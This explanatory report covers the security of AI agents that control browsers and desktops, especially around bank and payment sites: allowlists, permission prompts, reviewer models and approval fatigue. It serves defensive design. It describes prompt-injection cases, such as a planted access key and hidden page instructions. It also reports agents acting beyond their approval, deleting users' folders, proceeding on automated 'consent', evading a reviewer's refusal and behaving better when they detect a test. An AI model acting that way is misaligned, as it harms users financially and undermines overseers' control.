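Anthropic recommends that organisations start with a restrictive allowlist and expand it as they get used to the extension. For organisations that have turned on its settings for HIPAA, the US law that protects medical information, the extension is off by default. If an owner turns it on, Claude still can't open any site until the owner allows specific sites or changes this default. Even then, Anthropic recommends against using the extension on pages with regulated data, and its contract for handling medical information doesn't cover the product.

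Security advisers disagree about how tightly companies should restrict the sites an agent can use. Harmonic Security recommends that most enterprises switch off both of Anthropic's browser tools or limit them to five to ten trusted sites. The middle tier of PromptArmor's advice, meant to balance usefulness and risk, allows sites by default and blocks sensitive ones such as password managers and billing pages.

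Whether an allowlist or a blocklist is better depends on the agent's work. If an agent collects invoices from the same eight suppliers every month, an allowlist of their eight sites takes almost no work to maintain. An agent that researches new suppliers needs to follow links to sites nobody could have listed in advance, and with an allowlist an administrator would have to approve each one. For that agent, a blocklist is probably the only practical option, perhaps in a browser that has no access to the company's accounts.

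An allowlist also has to be enforced. In one of the extension's approval modes, Claude proposed a plan that named the sites it expected to visit, and the user approved it. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* describes a test in which the user approved a plan to summarise a page, but Claude then went to Wikipedia, which was not in the plan. The visit was harmless, and Zenity Labs thought Claude was acting in good faith, but the approved plan had not restricted Claude to the sites it named.

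Even a properly enforced allowlist controls only which sites the agent reaches. Harmonic Security describes an incident disclosed by Anthropic in which a malicious file contained an attacker's access key for Anthropic's own service. Claude uploaded files to that service, which was on the allowlist, but they went into the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed this by checking the key as well as the address, and concluded that an allowlist "may be better conceptualized as a capability grant". Similarly, letting an agent use a bank's site may also let it pay anyone the bank can send money to.

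Anthropic offers its allowlists and blocklists to organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans, so individuals who use Claude with their personal bank accounts must rely on the default categories, the permission prompts and their own precautions.

### Blocking harmless work, and asking instead

Category blocks stop a lot of useful work that carries little risk of losing money. A block on financial services can prevent an agent from comparing mortgage rates or looking up a bank's opening hours. It also hinders bookkeeping. Anthropic's example of a good task for the extension is collecting invoices from several suppliers' sites and putting the amounts in a budget spreadsheet. The obvious next step is to check the bank statement to see which invoices the company has paid, but the 2025 rule would have prevented Claude from doing that.

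Having the agent ask for permission solves this problem, since the user can agree when there is a good reason to open the site. It also lets the user notice a request that makes no sense. If an agent that is supposed to be looking for a recipe asks to open a bank's site, something has probably gone wrong.

People get tired of answering permission requests. Suppose a user wants the agent to open, scroll through and download 12 monthly statements. If the user allows one action at a time, that makes 36 requests. Anthropic also offers a standing permission for the whole site, but Claude still asks before each download, so 12 requests would remain. The standing permission also stays in place after the task is done, until the user revokes it. Zenity Labs warns that approval fatigue tempts people to turn approvals off altogether.

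A block also works in some situations where a permission request might not. In May 2026 the security company Manifold Security reported that another extension in the same browser could forge clicks and start tasks in Claude without the user's involvement. According to Travis Media, users who had kept approvals on still saw a confirmation screen for the forged tasks. A firm block on banks would have applied whether approvals were on or off. Anthropic's permissions guide describes a "Skip all approvals" mode, in which Claude doesn't pause to ask, and mentions no exception for financial sites.

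Asking for permission is therefore a reasonable default when someone supervises the agent, while a block is safer for tasks that run unattended. Neither lets the user give the agent access to a statement but not the transfer form when both are on the same site. For a summary of last month's spending, the user can often avoid this problem by downloading the statement and giving the agent the file. The agent can then read the private information in the statement but can't access the account.

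## How is an agent given access to the screen, and what can it then see?

Computer use lets an agent control the whole screen, which is the broadest access a user can give it. Anthropic warns that no sandbox separates Claude from the user's applications. When Claude runs a command in Claude Code, a sandbox can restrict which files and network addresses the command reaches, but clicks on the screen have no such restriction. An application responds to Claude's click as if the user had clicked.

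Developers limit computer use mainly by application. In March 2026, Anthropic brought the feature to Claude Code and its desktop assistant Cowork, at first only on Macs, according to heise online's *Claude's Computer Use is coming to Cowork and Code*.

### Turning on screen control

Suppose the treasurer of a small club keeps its accounts in an old Mac program that has no connector, and wants Claude to copy the monthly totals into a spreadsheet. Computer use is off by default, so the treasurer first has to turn it on. macOS then asks for two permissions. Anthropic's *Desktop application*, a guide to Claude Code in the desktop app, explains that Accessibility lets Claude click, type and scroll, while Screen Recording lets it see the screen. Neither permission is limited to the accounting program. Anthropic's software has to restrict Claude to that program, and if it fails, macOS won't stop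 Claude from using another one.

The first time in a session that Claude needs the accounting program, a prompt lets the treasurer allow access for that session or deny it. According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, which covers the text-terminal version of Claude Code, the prompt shows the applications Claude wants to control, any extras such as clipboard access, and how many other applications the software will hide. Claude can ask for the accounting program and the spreadsheet together.

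The prompt warns users about some applications that give Claude access to far more than their own windows. It describes a terminal or a code editor as "equivalent to shell access", so Claude could run commands on the computer. Finder, the Mac's file manager, can read or write any file, and System Settings can change the computer's settings. Users can still approve all of these applications. Claude also needs approval for Finder to click on the desktop or the Dock, the Mac's row of application icons, so someone who only wants Claude to open a program from the Dock may also give it access to every file.

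Once the treasurer agrees, the software hides the other visible applications and Claude starts working from screenshots. In the terminal version, the terminal window stays visible to the user but doesn't appear in the screenshots, so Claude can't mistake text from its own session for something new on the screen. Pressing Esc in any application stops Claude at once. The software intercepts that key press, so a prompt injection can't use it to dismiss a dialog box. The hidden applications return when Claude finishes its turn.

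On recent versions of macOS, Claude in Cowork works in background windows by default, without taking over the pointer or keyboard. It asks before using the full screen for the first time in each session.

Claude uses the screen here only because the treasurer's program has no connector. A connector would have been faster and would probably have exposed less, since it could have returned only the 12 monthly totals. A screenshot also shows whatever else is in the window, such as members' names and the club's bank details.

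### Viewing, clicking and typing

Approving an application in Claude Code doesn't always give Claude full control of it. Anthropic has set three levels, which users can't change:

| Level | Applications | What Claude can do |
|---|---|---|
| View only | Browsers, trading platforms | See them in screenshots |
| Click only | Terminals, code editors | Click and scroll, but not type |
| Full control | Everything else | Click, type, drag and use keyboard shortcuts |

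The two lower levels push Claude towards tools with their own permission checks, such as the Chrome extension for websites. They still leave some risk. For example, most code editors have a button that runs the code on screen, and Claude can click it.

View-only access lets an agent read a bank statement without being able to use the transfer form, which a website block can't do. The user opens the statement in a browser and Claude reads it from a screenshot. Claude can't scroll at this level, so the user has to bring each part of the statement into view. The limit applies only to screen control, so if the user has also installed the Chrome extension and let Claude use the bank's site, Claude can click there.

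Anthropic's support page on computer use describes a stricter rule, under which Claude's software blocks investment, trading and cryptocurrency applications by default. The page covers both Cowork and Claude Code, but it refers Claude Code users to that product's own documentation, where both guides list trading platforms as view-only. Cowork therefore probably blocks these applications by default, while Claude Code lets Claude view them. Under either rule, Claude can't place a trade by clicking in a trading application, but in Claude Code it may see what the user owns.

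Banking applications get less protection than trading ones. Neither rule mentions them, so in Claude Code a bank's desktop program appears to fall under "everything else", as does accounting software that can send payments. Claude gets full control of applications in that category once the user approves them. Anthropic advises users not to give Claude access to banking applications, and users of the desktop app can add them to its blocklist. The terminal version of Claude Code doesn't have a blocklist yet, so its users have to decline each request themselves.

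### When a click opens another application

Claude can affect an application that the user never approved. For example, Anthropic says a link in an email program may open in Chrome even though the user hasn't given Claude permission to use Chrome. The company can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening.

Opening a page is sometimes enough to do harm. Some emailed links confirm a new address or approve a login as soon as someone opens them, and Chrome opens them with the user's logins. Most banks require more than one click to send money, so opening a link is unlikely to empty an account, but it might be enough to let an attacker into one of the user's accounts.

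The app blocklist has the same weakness. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may affect a denied application indirectly through an allowed one. For instance, if a user denies the bank's program but approves Finder, Claude could still move or delete the bank program's files. Anthropic's software controls which windows Claude can see and click in, but not what the applications do in response.

### What a screenshot gives away

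An agent can leak information from an application in which it can't click anything. Suppose a user of Claude Code has approved a trading platform, which is view-only, and an email program, which Claude controls fully. Claude could read the user's holdings on the trading platform and type them into an email. The access levels apply to each application separately and don't restrict what Claude does with information it has already seen. A hostile page in a view-only browser may also contain a prompt injection that Claude then follows in the email program.

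Private information in a screenshot, such as a bank balance, can also remain stored after the task ends, even if the user closes the bank's tab. Anthropic says that when Claude works in Chrome, everything visible in the tabs it is using becomes part of the conversation. The software saves side panel sessions to the user's history, and the user can reopen them on other devices. An automated check that screens Claude's actions can also receive the latest screenshot, and Anthropic can keep a copy in its record of the check.

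Anthropic's software shrinks screenshots before the model receives them. In the terminal version of Claude Code, an image from a 16-inch MacBook Pro goes from 3456×2234 to roughly 1372×887, about a sixth as many pixels. This does little for privacy, because large text such as a balance remains readable, but it may make small characters harder to tell apart. Anthropic suggests enlarging text that Claude can't read. That seems wise for any task that involves account numbers, because OpenAI's Operator misread long strings on the screen.

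On a Mac, an agent may not need a picture of the screen. MacStories' *OpenAI's New Codex App Has the Best 'Computer Use' Feature* reports that OpenAI's Codex also reads the "accessibility hierarchy", a structured description of an application's contents that assistive tools such as screen readers use. This description may include text that has scrolled out of view. The Accessibility permission can therefore let an agent read an application's contents, even though it sounds as if it covers only clicking and typing. OpenAI also notes that Codex can interact with the clipboard in the application it is using, and people often copy passwords to the clipboard.

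Hiding other windows gives some protection, since a screenshot can't capture a bank page that isn't on display. A separate browser profile without bank logins gives more, and the browser built into Claude Code starts with such a profile.

### OpenAI's and Microsoft's desktop agents

OpenAI's desktop agent needs the same two macOS permissions as Claude and also asks before it uses each application. It differs mainly in what OpenAI rules out. The agent can't operate terminals or Codex itself, because it could use them to get around Codex's security policies. It also can't log in as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts, which stops it from clicking "Allow" on a request meant for its user. These exclusions protect the computer more than the user's money. For financial risks, OpenAI relies more on advice, such as keeping sensitive applications closed and staying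 present when the agent changes payment settings.

Users can loosen OpenAI's limits considerably. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* describes a July 2026 test of OpenAI's desktop app, which had recently combined ChatGPT and Codex. The tester turned on a setting that lets ChatGPT control any application, and ChatGPT then used Spotify, the design program InDesign and the Mac App Store. It still asked for permission before each step, "to an almost irritating level".

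A separate setting governs files and commands. By default, ChatGPT must ask before editing files outside its own workspace, but OpenAI's *Permission modes* describes a full access mode in which it can edit any file and run commands without approval. Codex deleted some users' home folders, where a Mac keeps personal files. According to TechFinitive, this happened only with full access on. An OpenAI engineer called it "an honest mistake" by the AI, which had been trying to set up a temporary folder. Restricting which applications the agent could click in wouldn't have prevented the deletions.

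OpenAI also sells computer use to companies, while Anthropic offers it only on individual plans. A company's administrator can allow or block particular applications for OpenAI's agent. On Windows, the rules for ordinary programs check the publisher's verified signature as well as product details, so renaming a blocked program's file isn't enough to unblock it.

Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes a preview in which Copilot Actions, an agent that clicks and types in Windows programs, gets its own Windows account and desktop instead of sharing the user's. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) adds that this limits how much the agent can see of what the user is doing. The programs it opens run under the agent's account, so a browser should start without the user's logins. If the agent clicked a link in an email, the page should open in that signed-out browser,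 which would make the problem Anthropic describes much less serious.

The separation is incomplete, because by default the agent can use any application installed for all users of the computer. It can also request access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. The user can choose to always allow this, be asked each time or never allow it, but the choice applies to all six folders together. Someone who wants help sorting holiday photos therefore also shares Downloads, where bank statements often end up. Microsoft states that an agent's privileges should be "granular, specific and time bound", and permanent access to all six folders seems inconsistent with that.

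| | Claude | ChatGPT and Codex | Copilot Actions (2025 preview) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | The user's desktop | The user's desktop | A separate desktop and account |
| What the user approves | Each application | Each application, or any application | Access to six folders as a group |
| Terminals | Click only, in Claude Code | Off limits | No specific rule |
| The user's browser logins | Available through the Chrome extension | Available if it uses the user's browser | Should be absent |

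Microsoft has kept working on isolation since that preview. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) reported that the company made its execution containers for agents generally available in October 2026. Microsoft also planned to let administrators manage some of them through Intune, its service for controlling company computers.

### How long access lasts

An approval can outlast the task that prompted it. In Claude Code, permission to use an application ends with the session, or after 30 minutes if the session came from Dispatch, a feature that lets users assign work from their phones. The shorter period makes sense when nobody is at the computer. Approval for a website can last longer, because Claude Code's built-in browser has an "Always allow" option that saves the approval until the user revokes it.

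OpenAI offers "Always allow" for applications too. A user who picks it for an email program while looking for one receipt also gives ChatGPT access to that program for later tasks. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains where to review and remove these approvals. Employers can stop staff from saving them.

In May 2026 OpenAI also began letting Codex use a locked Mac, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Codex Can Now Use Your Mac Even When It's Locked* (2026). If the user has turned this on, Codex briefly unlocks the computer for an active task and covers every display so that passers-by can't see the desktop. It locks the Mac again if anyone touches the keyboard or mouse. These precautions don't protect against mistakes the agent makes while its user is out. OpenAI advises users to stay present for payment and password settings, so it would be sensible to take financial applications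 off the "Always allow" list before enabling locked use. An administrator can prevent employees from enabling locked use, but OpenAI warns that this doesn't turn it off for anyone who has already enabled it.

The information an agent can see may also build up over time. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced Computer History, which lets ChatGPT refer to the user's recent activity in applications and on websites. It replaced an earlier preview that used screenshots, according to *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Tarre, 2026). The feature is off by default, and users choose which applications and sites to include.

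Website sign-ins can also last beyond a task. ChatGPT Work, the part of ChatGPT that carries out tasks, can use a cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer and has none of the logins from the user's own browser. In July 2026 this browser couldn't sign in to websites or complete payments, and according to an earlier version of OpenAI's instructions, the task would stop if a site required either. In August OpenAI began letting users sign in. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* now says that a sign-in remains available to future tasks until it expires or the user clears the site's data. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a reviewer who signed in to two sites on an iPhone and could then use the same sessions from a Mac.

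OpenAI keeps the password from the model and doesn't store it. The user types it into a secure form that sends it directly to the remote browser, after a second model has checked the request for signs of phishing. The password manager 1Password similarly fills in logins for Claude, so that passwords and one-time codes never enter Claude's context. This protection is useful because a thief may be able to use a stolen password from another computer until the owner changes it. But it doesn't limit what the agent can do after the login. On a bank's site, the agent can still reach the transfer form.

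Suppose a user signs in to an electricity company's site on Monday so that ChatGPT can compare tariffs. On Thursday, during an unrelated task, ChatGPT reads a page with a hidden instruction to change the account's contact details. If the session is still open, ChatGPT could make the change without the password. By default it asks for permission to visit new websites, so it may not ask again about this one, although OpenAI designed it to seek separate confirmation before actions that are hard to reverse. The risk is greater for shops and email accounts than for banks, which usually end idle sessions quickly. Clearing the site's data on Monday would close the session, but the user would have to sign in again for the next task that needed it.

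## What stops an agent from sending money once it is on the page?

Four controls can stop a payment after an agent has opened a bank's transfer form or a shop's checkout page. The software that carries out the agent's clicks can block some operations, whatever the model requests. The developer can train the model to refuse. A second model can review each action before the software performs it. The user can confirm or reject the payment. These controls are listed roughly from strongest to weakest, with the user last because people are poor at noticing dangerous requests.

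### Operations the software refuses

Software can block an operation most easily when the operation has a name. If a bank's connector has separate operations for reading balances and making transfers, the developer can leave out the second, so the agent cannot make transfers through it. On a web page, the agent only requests a click at some position. The software has to work out whether the click would land on a payment button, which might be labelled "Continue" or sit inside a frame from another company.

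One solution is to permit only a fixed list of inputs. OpenAI gives developers a sample program for an agent that types a short note into a text editor. The program brings the editor to the front before every action and refuses any input except typing that note, selecting all the text and saving. The agent couldn't pay anyone even if a banking window were open next to the editor. It couldn't do any other work either, so this method suits an agent with a fixed task much better than a general assistant.

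General assistants tend to have software limits on operations that are easy to recognise. For example, in every approval mode, Cowork asks the user before permanently deleting files, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely*. Payments are harder to recognise, and both Anthropic and OpenAI rely heavily on training to prevent unwanted ones. In its newer guide for developers, OpenAI recommends putting controls, including a list of permitted actions, in the application as well as in the model's instructions.

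### Training the model to refuse, or to ask

OpenAI's 2025 agents refused most forbidden financial tasks, but not all. In tests for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the July 2025 agent refused 97 per cent of disallowed tasks, such as gambling, and 89 per cent of high-stakes tasks, such as account transfers. It refused high-stakes tasks less often than either earlier version of Operator: the original had refused 92 per cent and the May 2025 version 98 per cent.

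A model can also refuse too much. In May, OpenAI (2025) compared the two versions of Operator and found that the original wrongly refused 30 per cent of acceptable tasks, while its successor wrongly refused 13 per cent. The successor also refused 100 per cent of prohibited financial activities, up from 97 per cent, so better training can reduce both kinds of error at once.

These refusal tests cover only one cause of loss, which is a user requesting a forbidden transfer. Confirmations are meant to catch the agent's own mistakes. The July 2025 agent asked for confirmation before 91 per cent of the actions that required it, a figure OpenAI considered an underestimate because of flaws in the test. It asked before completing a financial transaction in 100 per cent of cases.

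A perfect score is reassuring, but OpenAI didn't publish the number of cases, so it's hard to judge how strong the evidence is. With 100 cases, for example, an agent that failed to ask 3 per cent of the time would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of a perfect score, so the test would rule out frequent failures but not rare ones.

OpenAI advises developers who build their own agents to use three levels of confirmation. The user must take over for the final step of a password change. The agent must always ask immediately before confirming a financial transaction, sending a message or deleting data. It can upload a file or log in to a site the user asked to visit without asking again if the original request gave explicit permission. Treating a password change more strictly than a payment of any size is a little odd, although a thief who changes a password can lock the owner out.

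OpenAI also treats typing sensitive data into a form as sending it, so an agent should ask before it types a card number, unless the user has already approved that specific use. Asking only at the "Pay" button would be too late, because a web page can read the number before the agent submits the form.

More recent tests measure how often agents make payments nobody authorised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the company's models in realistic workplace applications, including email, web browsing and sales. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks confusing, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but each task had a safe solution. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is written instructions on when the agent should stop and ask. Users get the policy by default.

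| Model | Unauthorised transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

With the written policy, GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra did without it. The policy helped Astra much less, presumably because Astra had already learned most of what it requires. Even with the policy, Astra's rate was 4.3 per cent. Ordinary use should produce fewer errors than tests designed to cause them, but Astra may behave better when it detects signs of a test. In a separate simulation of coding work, its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 per cent of cases, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol.

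An agent may also ask for permission and then go ahead without it. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether it would attack systems outside its assignment. OpenAI reports that Astra often tried to ask the user for permission (81 per cent), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27 per cent). In some of these cases, it had identified the messages as automated in its reasoning. The tests didn't involve payments, but the same thing could happen whenever the model itself decides whether the user has agreed. Software can prevent this by blocking the click until the user presses a real button.

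### Watch mode

OpenAI's July 2025 agent kept Operator's watch mode, which pauses the agent when the user looks away. Watch mode came on when, for example, the agent was logged in to an email or bank account, and it stayed on for the rest of the task. A user who sees the agent enter the wrong amount has a chance to stop it, even if the agent doesn't ask first.

Watch mode can detect whether someone is present, but not whether they are paying attention. A user could keep the conversation open while talking on the phone. Watch mode also removes much of the reason for using an agent, since watching the agent pay a bill takes about as long as paying it yourself.

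OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT agent* still lists watch mode for certain sites. By contrast, OpenAI says its newer cloud browser can keep working after the user closes the computer or turns off the phone. The company says the browser pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation, but a user who is away can't catch a payment that the agent fails to ask about.

### Which of Anthropic's prohibitions are enforced?

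Anthropic's rules for Claude in the browser look stricter than OpenAI's because they prohibit purchases, financial transactions and trades outright. Anthropic also prohibits Claude from creating accounts, handling sensitive credit card data, giving investment advice and following instructions found in emails or web content. The company doesn't explain how it enforces these rules.

At least some of the list must depend on the model's judgement. No simple filter can tell investment advice from an explanation of how shares work, or decide whether Claude is obeying an email or just using information from it. A filter could block known checkout pages, but it would miss many shops.

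Anthropic's guidance for Cowork, which can use the same browser extension, suggests that Claude can sometimes make purchases despite the ban. It tells users to switch to manual approval when mistakes would be hard to undo, and gives purchases as an example. It also holds users responsible for any purchases or financial transactions that Claude makes for them. Cowork also works through connectors and desktop applications, so the guidance may be meant for those, but Anthropic doesn't say so.

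For control of the whole screen, Anthropic is clearer, since it openly describes the limits on fund transfers and stock trades as trained ones.

| Anthropic's limit | How it works |
|---|---|
| Websites on an organisation's blocklist | Enforced by software |
| Investment and cryptocurrency applications in Cowork | Enforced by software, by default |
| Permission before permanently deleting files in Cowork | Apparently enforced, through a prompt in which the user must select "Allow" |
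| No fund transfers or stock trades through screen control | Trained |
| No purchases, transactions or trades in the browser | Unclear, and safest to treat as trained |

A user can't settle the last row by asking Claude to buy something cheap, because a refusal could come from either training or software. A model that refuses because of its training might agree later if the request is worded differently.

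### A second model as reviewer

A second model can check an action that the first has decided to take. Anthropic developed a version of this for Claude Code, called auto mode, and describes it in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. For riskier ones, the reviewing model first gives a quick yes or no, favouring blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same information again and reasons about it before deciding.

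The second stage makes auto mode wrongly block far fewer actions, but it also lets through more that should be blocked. The quick check alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, while both stages together wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent. Anthropic also tested 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick check alone missed 6.6 per cent of these, and both stages together missed 17 per cent, or about 9.

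The reviewer sees the user's messages and the actions Claude requests, but not Claude's explanations or the contents of the files and pages it has read. Anthropic hides the explanations so that Claude can't talk the reviewer into approving an action, and the files and pages so that any instructions an attacker has planted in them don't reach the reviewer.

Hiding the pages also prevents the reviewer from checking where a value came from, which matters for payments. If the user writes "pay my electricity bill" and Claude enters an account number, Claude might have taken the number from the bank's list of saved payees, taken it from a fraudulent email or made it up. The reviewer might block the payment because the user never gave that number, or allow it because the user did ask for a payment. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions that got through, it found that the reviewer had usually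 recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some proposed code changes didn't authorise Claude to overwrite the project's history.

When Claude works in Chrome, Anthropic's automated check can also receive the latest screenshot. The screenshot may let the check read the payment form, but it probably exposes the check to anything an attacker has written on the page.

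Anthropic has improved the reviewer since its first tests. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12 per cent of them at first, and 7 per cent after Anthropic gave it more information about the systems it was protecting. The reviewer has also caught violations of least privilege inside Anthropic. In one case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. The reviewer blocked the attempt because the role did not match the request.

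OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands from its Codex agent. OpenAI also adapted it for dots, the always-on agents it launched in September 2026, and tested whether it would stop them from spending money without sufficient approval. For the test, the company edited records of its employees' dots to make an action improper, for instance by deleting the user's permission. OpenAI found that the reviewer generally did well, but slightly less well when it was unclear what the user had authorised.

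Blocking an action helps only if the agent doesn't then find another way to do it. In a separate test that began just after Auto-review had refused an action, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal 5 per cent of the time, usually with a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

A second reviewer seems to help most when a model often behaves in unintended ways. Tenten, a technology site, reports OpenAI figures from a computer-use test in which Auto-review cut Sol's rate of unintended behaviour from 22.0 to 4.3 per cent, but Astra's only from 2.4 to 1.8 per cent.

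### The three approval modes

Users of Claude in Chrome choose how much checking they want. Anthropic offers three modes:

| Mode | Who checks each action | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Manually approve | The user | Anything the user approves without reading, and most later actions on a site that the user has allowed in general |
| Automatically approve | A model | Actions that look like what the user asked for but have the wrong payee or amount |
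| Skip all approvals | Nobody | Anything that the model's training and the blocked sites don't prevent |

Automatic approval is the default when the extension runs as a Cowork session. Anthropic began making it the default in Claude Code in August 2026 and planned to extend it to most Claude apps in late October. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

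Anthropic's descriptions of the third mode, "Skip all approvals", conflict. It says that Claude doesn't pause to ask in this mode, but also that Claude always needs the user's explicit permission to enter sensitive information or grant an authorisation. If the second rule relies on Claude to ask, it is another limit that Claude has been trained to follow.

The choice of mode may also matter less when Claude controls the whole screen. Anthropic warns that Claude then clicks and types without the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools. Claude asks before using each application, but a user who has approved accounting software may not get another prompt before Claude sends a payment from it.

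A scheduled task may run while the user is asleep. Anthropic recommends not scheduling any task that makes purchases.

### Do people notice a bad request?

Users approve 97 per cent of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. Most prompts are for routine commands that a careful person would approve too, so the high rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless.

An experiment with 1,053 paid testers gives better evidence. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which it never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent.

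The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after they had seen 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's performance didn't change with the length of the session.

Adding a person to the automatic check would have made little difference. Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those. Using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

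These results may not apply directly to payments. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no money at stake, and a computer command is harder to understand than a request to pay $84 to an electricity company. People may well check a request more closely when it would spend their own money. Anthropic also used the study to justify making auto mode the default, so an independent test with payment prompts would be valuable.

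Anthropic found a similar difference in real use, although the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of the manually approved ones contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

Many people avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

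As a rough estimate for payments, suppose an agent is about to send money to the wrong account. It asks for confirmation 91 per cent of the time, as ChatGPT agent did before actions in general, and the user notices the problem 13.6 per cent of the time. Confirmation then prevents about 12 per cent of the bad payments (0.91 × 0.136). If the agent always asked, the figure would rise only to 13.6 per cent. If it still asked 91 per cent of the time but the user noticed half the problems, the figure would rise to about 46 per cent. Developers can therefore prevent more bad payments with prompts that help people notice mistakes than by making the agent ask every time.

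### Approving the plan, every action or only payments

People seem to read plans more carefully than individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes but only 3 per cent of permission requests. Some of the difference probably has nothing to do with safety, since users may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

Approving a plan is a poor way to approve a payment because the plan comes too early. In the older version of Anthropic's Chrome side panel, Claude may propose a plan before it has opened the bill, so it can't state the final amount or the account number. The newer Cowork side panel doesn't ask for approval of a plan.

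Early approval also becomes less reliable as an agent takes on more work. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without the user pointing it out. It flagged 8.6 per cent of runs for moderate overreach, such as carrying information from one task into another, when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and 19.7 per cent when there were ten.

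Requiring the user to approve every action has the opposite problem of too many prompts. If paying a bill takes 30 clicks and entries, a user who pays four bills a month sees 120 prompts, and only four of them send money. Anthropic's testers missed about 95 per cent of the dangerous commands after 50 prompts, which this user would reach during the second bill.

If the agent asks only about payments, the user sees four prompts a month and has a reason to read each one. But those prompts miss harmful actions that come before a payment or don't involve one, such as adding a new payee, changing the phone number that receives security codes or forwarding a password reset link. It is probably best to require the user's approval for payments and a few other actions that are hard to undo, and have a second model review the rest. OpenAI's list of actions that always need confirmation is close to this,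 but it also includes common actions such as sending any message, which could bring back prompt fatigue for someone who uses an agent for email.

### A payment prompt worth reading

A prompt that asks only whether the agent may click "Confirm" gives the user nothing to check. OpenAI advises that a confirmation should explain the action and its risk, and state what data the agent will share, with whom and why. For a payment, the user needs to see the payee, the amount and the source account, along with where the agent got each of them. A prompt for the electricity bill might look like this:

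| | Payment details | Where the agent got them |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | Northfield Electric, account ending 4471 | The bank's list of saved payees; last paid on November 3 |
| Amount | $84.20 (last month: $81.75) | The bill on Northfield's website, dated December 1 |
| From | Checking account ending 2210 | The user's request |
| If it is wrong | The bank can't cancel this payment once sent | The bank's transfer page |

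If a criminal emails the user claiming that Northfield has changed banks, and the agent believes it, a prompt with only the company's name and the amount would look the same as usual. In the fuller prompt, the first row would show an account ending 9032, taken from an email that arrived that morning, and a warning that it doesn't match the saved payee. The user might still approve the payment, but would have a reason to stop.

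The fuller prompt would also help people catch honest mistakes. If the agent misread $84.20 as $842.00, last month's amount would make the error obvious. Few people would notice one wrong digit in an account number, so software should compare the number with the saved payee and point out any difference.

Ordinary software should fill in the confirmation prompt by copying the payee and amount from the payment form. If the agent writes the prompt, a prompt injection could make it put "Northfield Electric" above a criminal's account number. Finding out where the agent got the payment details is harder, but the software could record every page and message the agent reads and search that record for the account number. This would work better for text than for screenshots, and a match wouldn't prove that the source was trustworthy.

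The user's approval should cover only the payment shown. If the amount or payee changes afterward, the software should cancel the approval and ask again. The software shouldn't accept a "yes" that appears on a web page or in an email, since OpenAI warns that text on the screen can't grant permission.

For large payments, the user could press the final button instead of approving the agent's click. ChatGPT agent already handles logins this way. It pauses, the user takes over the browser, and OpenAI captures no screenshots until the user hands control back. For a payment, the agent would fill in the form, and the user would check it on the bank's own page before sending the money. This adds a few seconds to each payment and requires the user to be at the computer. It protects the user only if software prevents the agent from pressing the button first.

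## Can an agent's permissions be worked out from its task?

To pay one electricity bill, an agent needs permission only to read the bill and make one payment to the electricity company. Researchers have built systems that work out such permissions from the user's request and enforce them with software outside the model. The best-tested of these systems stopped nearly all the attacks in a standard test, and the agent still completed about as many tasks. These systems work best when the request itself determines what the agent may do, and are weaker when the agent has to learn something important along the way, such as which account to pay.

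Most of them control tools, which are operations that an agent calls by name, such as send_money. The values the agent supplies with a call, such as the payee and the amount, are called arguments.

### Why developers don't leave the choice to the agent

Agents don't reliably follow an instruction to use the least powerful tool that will do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with six tools, any of which could finish the job, but three had needlessly broad powers. In one task, the agent has to record that an employee has a new manager. It can use the normal personnel system, which notifies people and logs the change, or write directly to the employee database and skip those steps.

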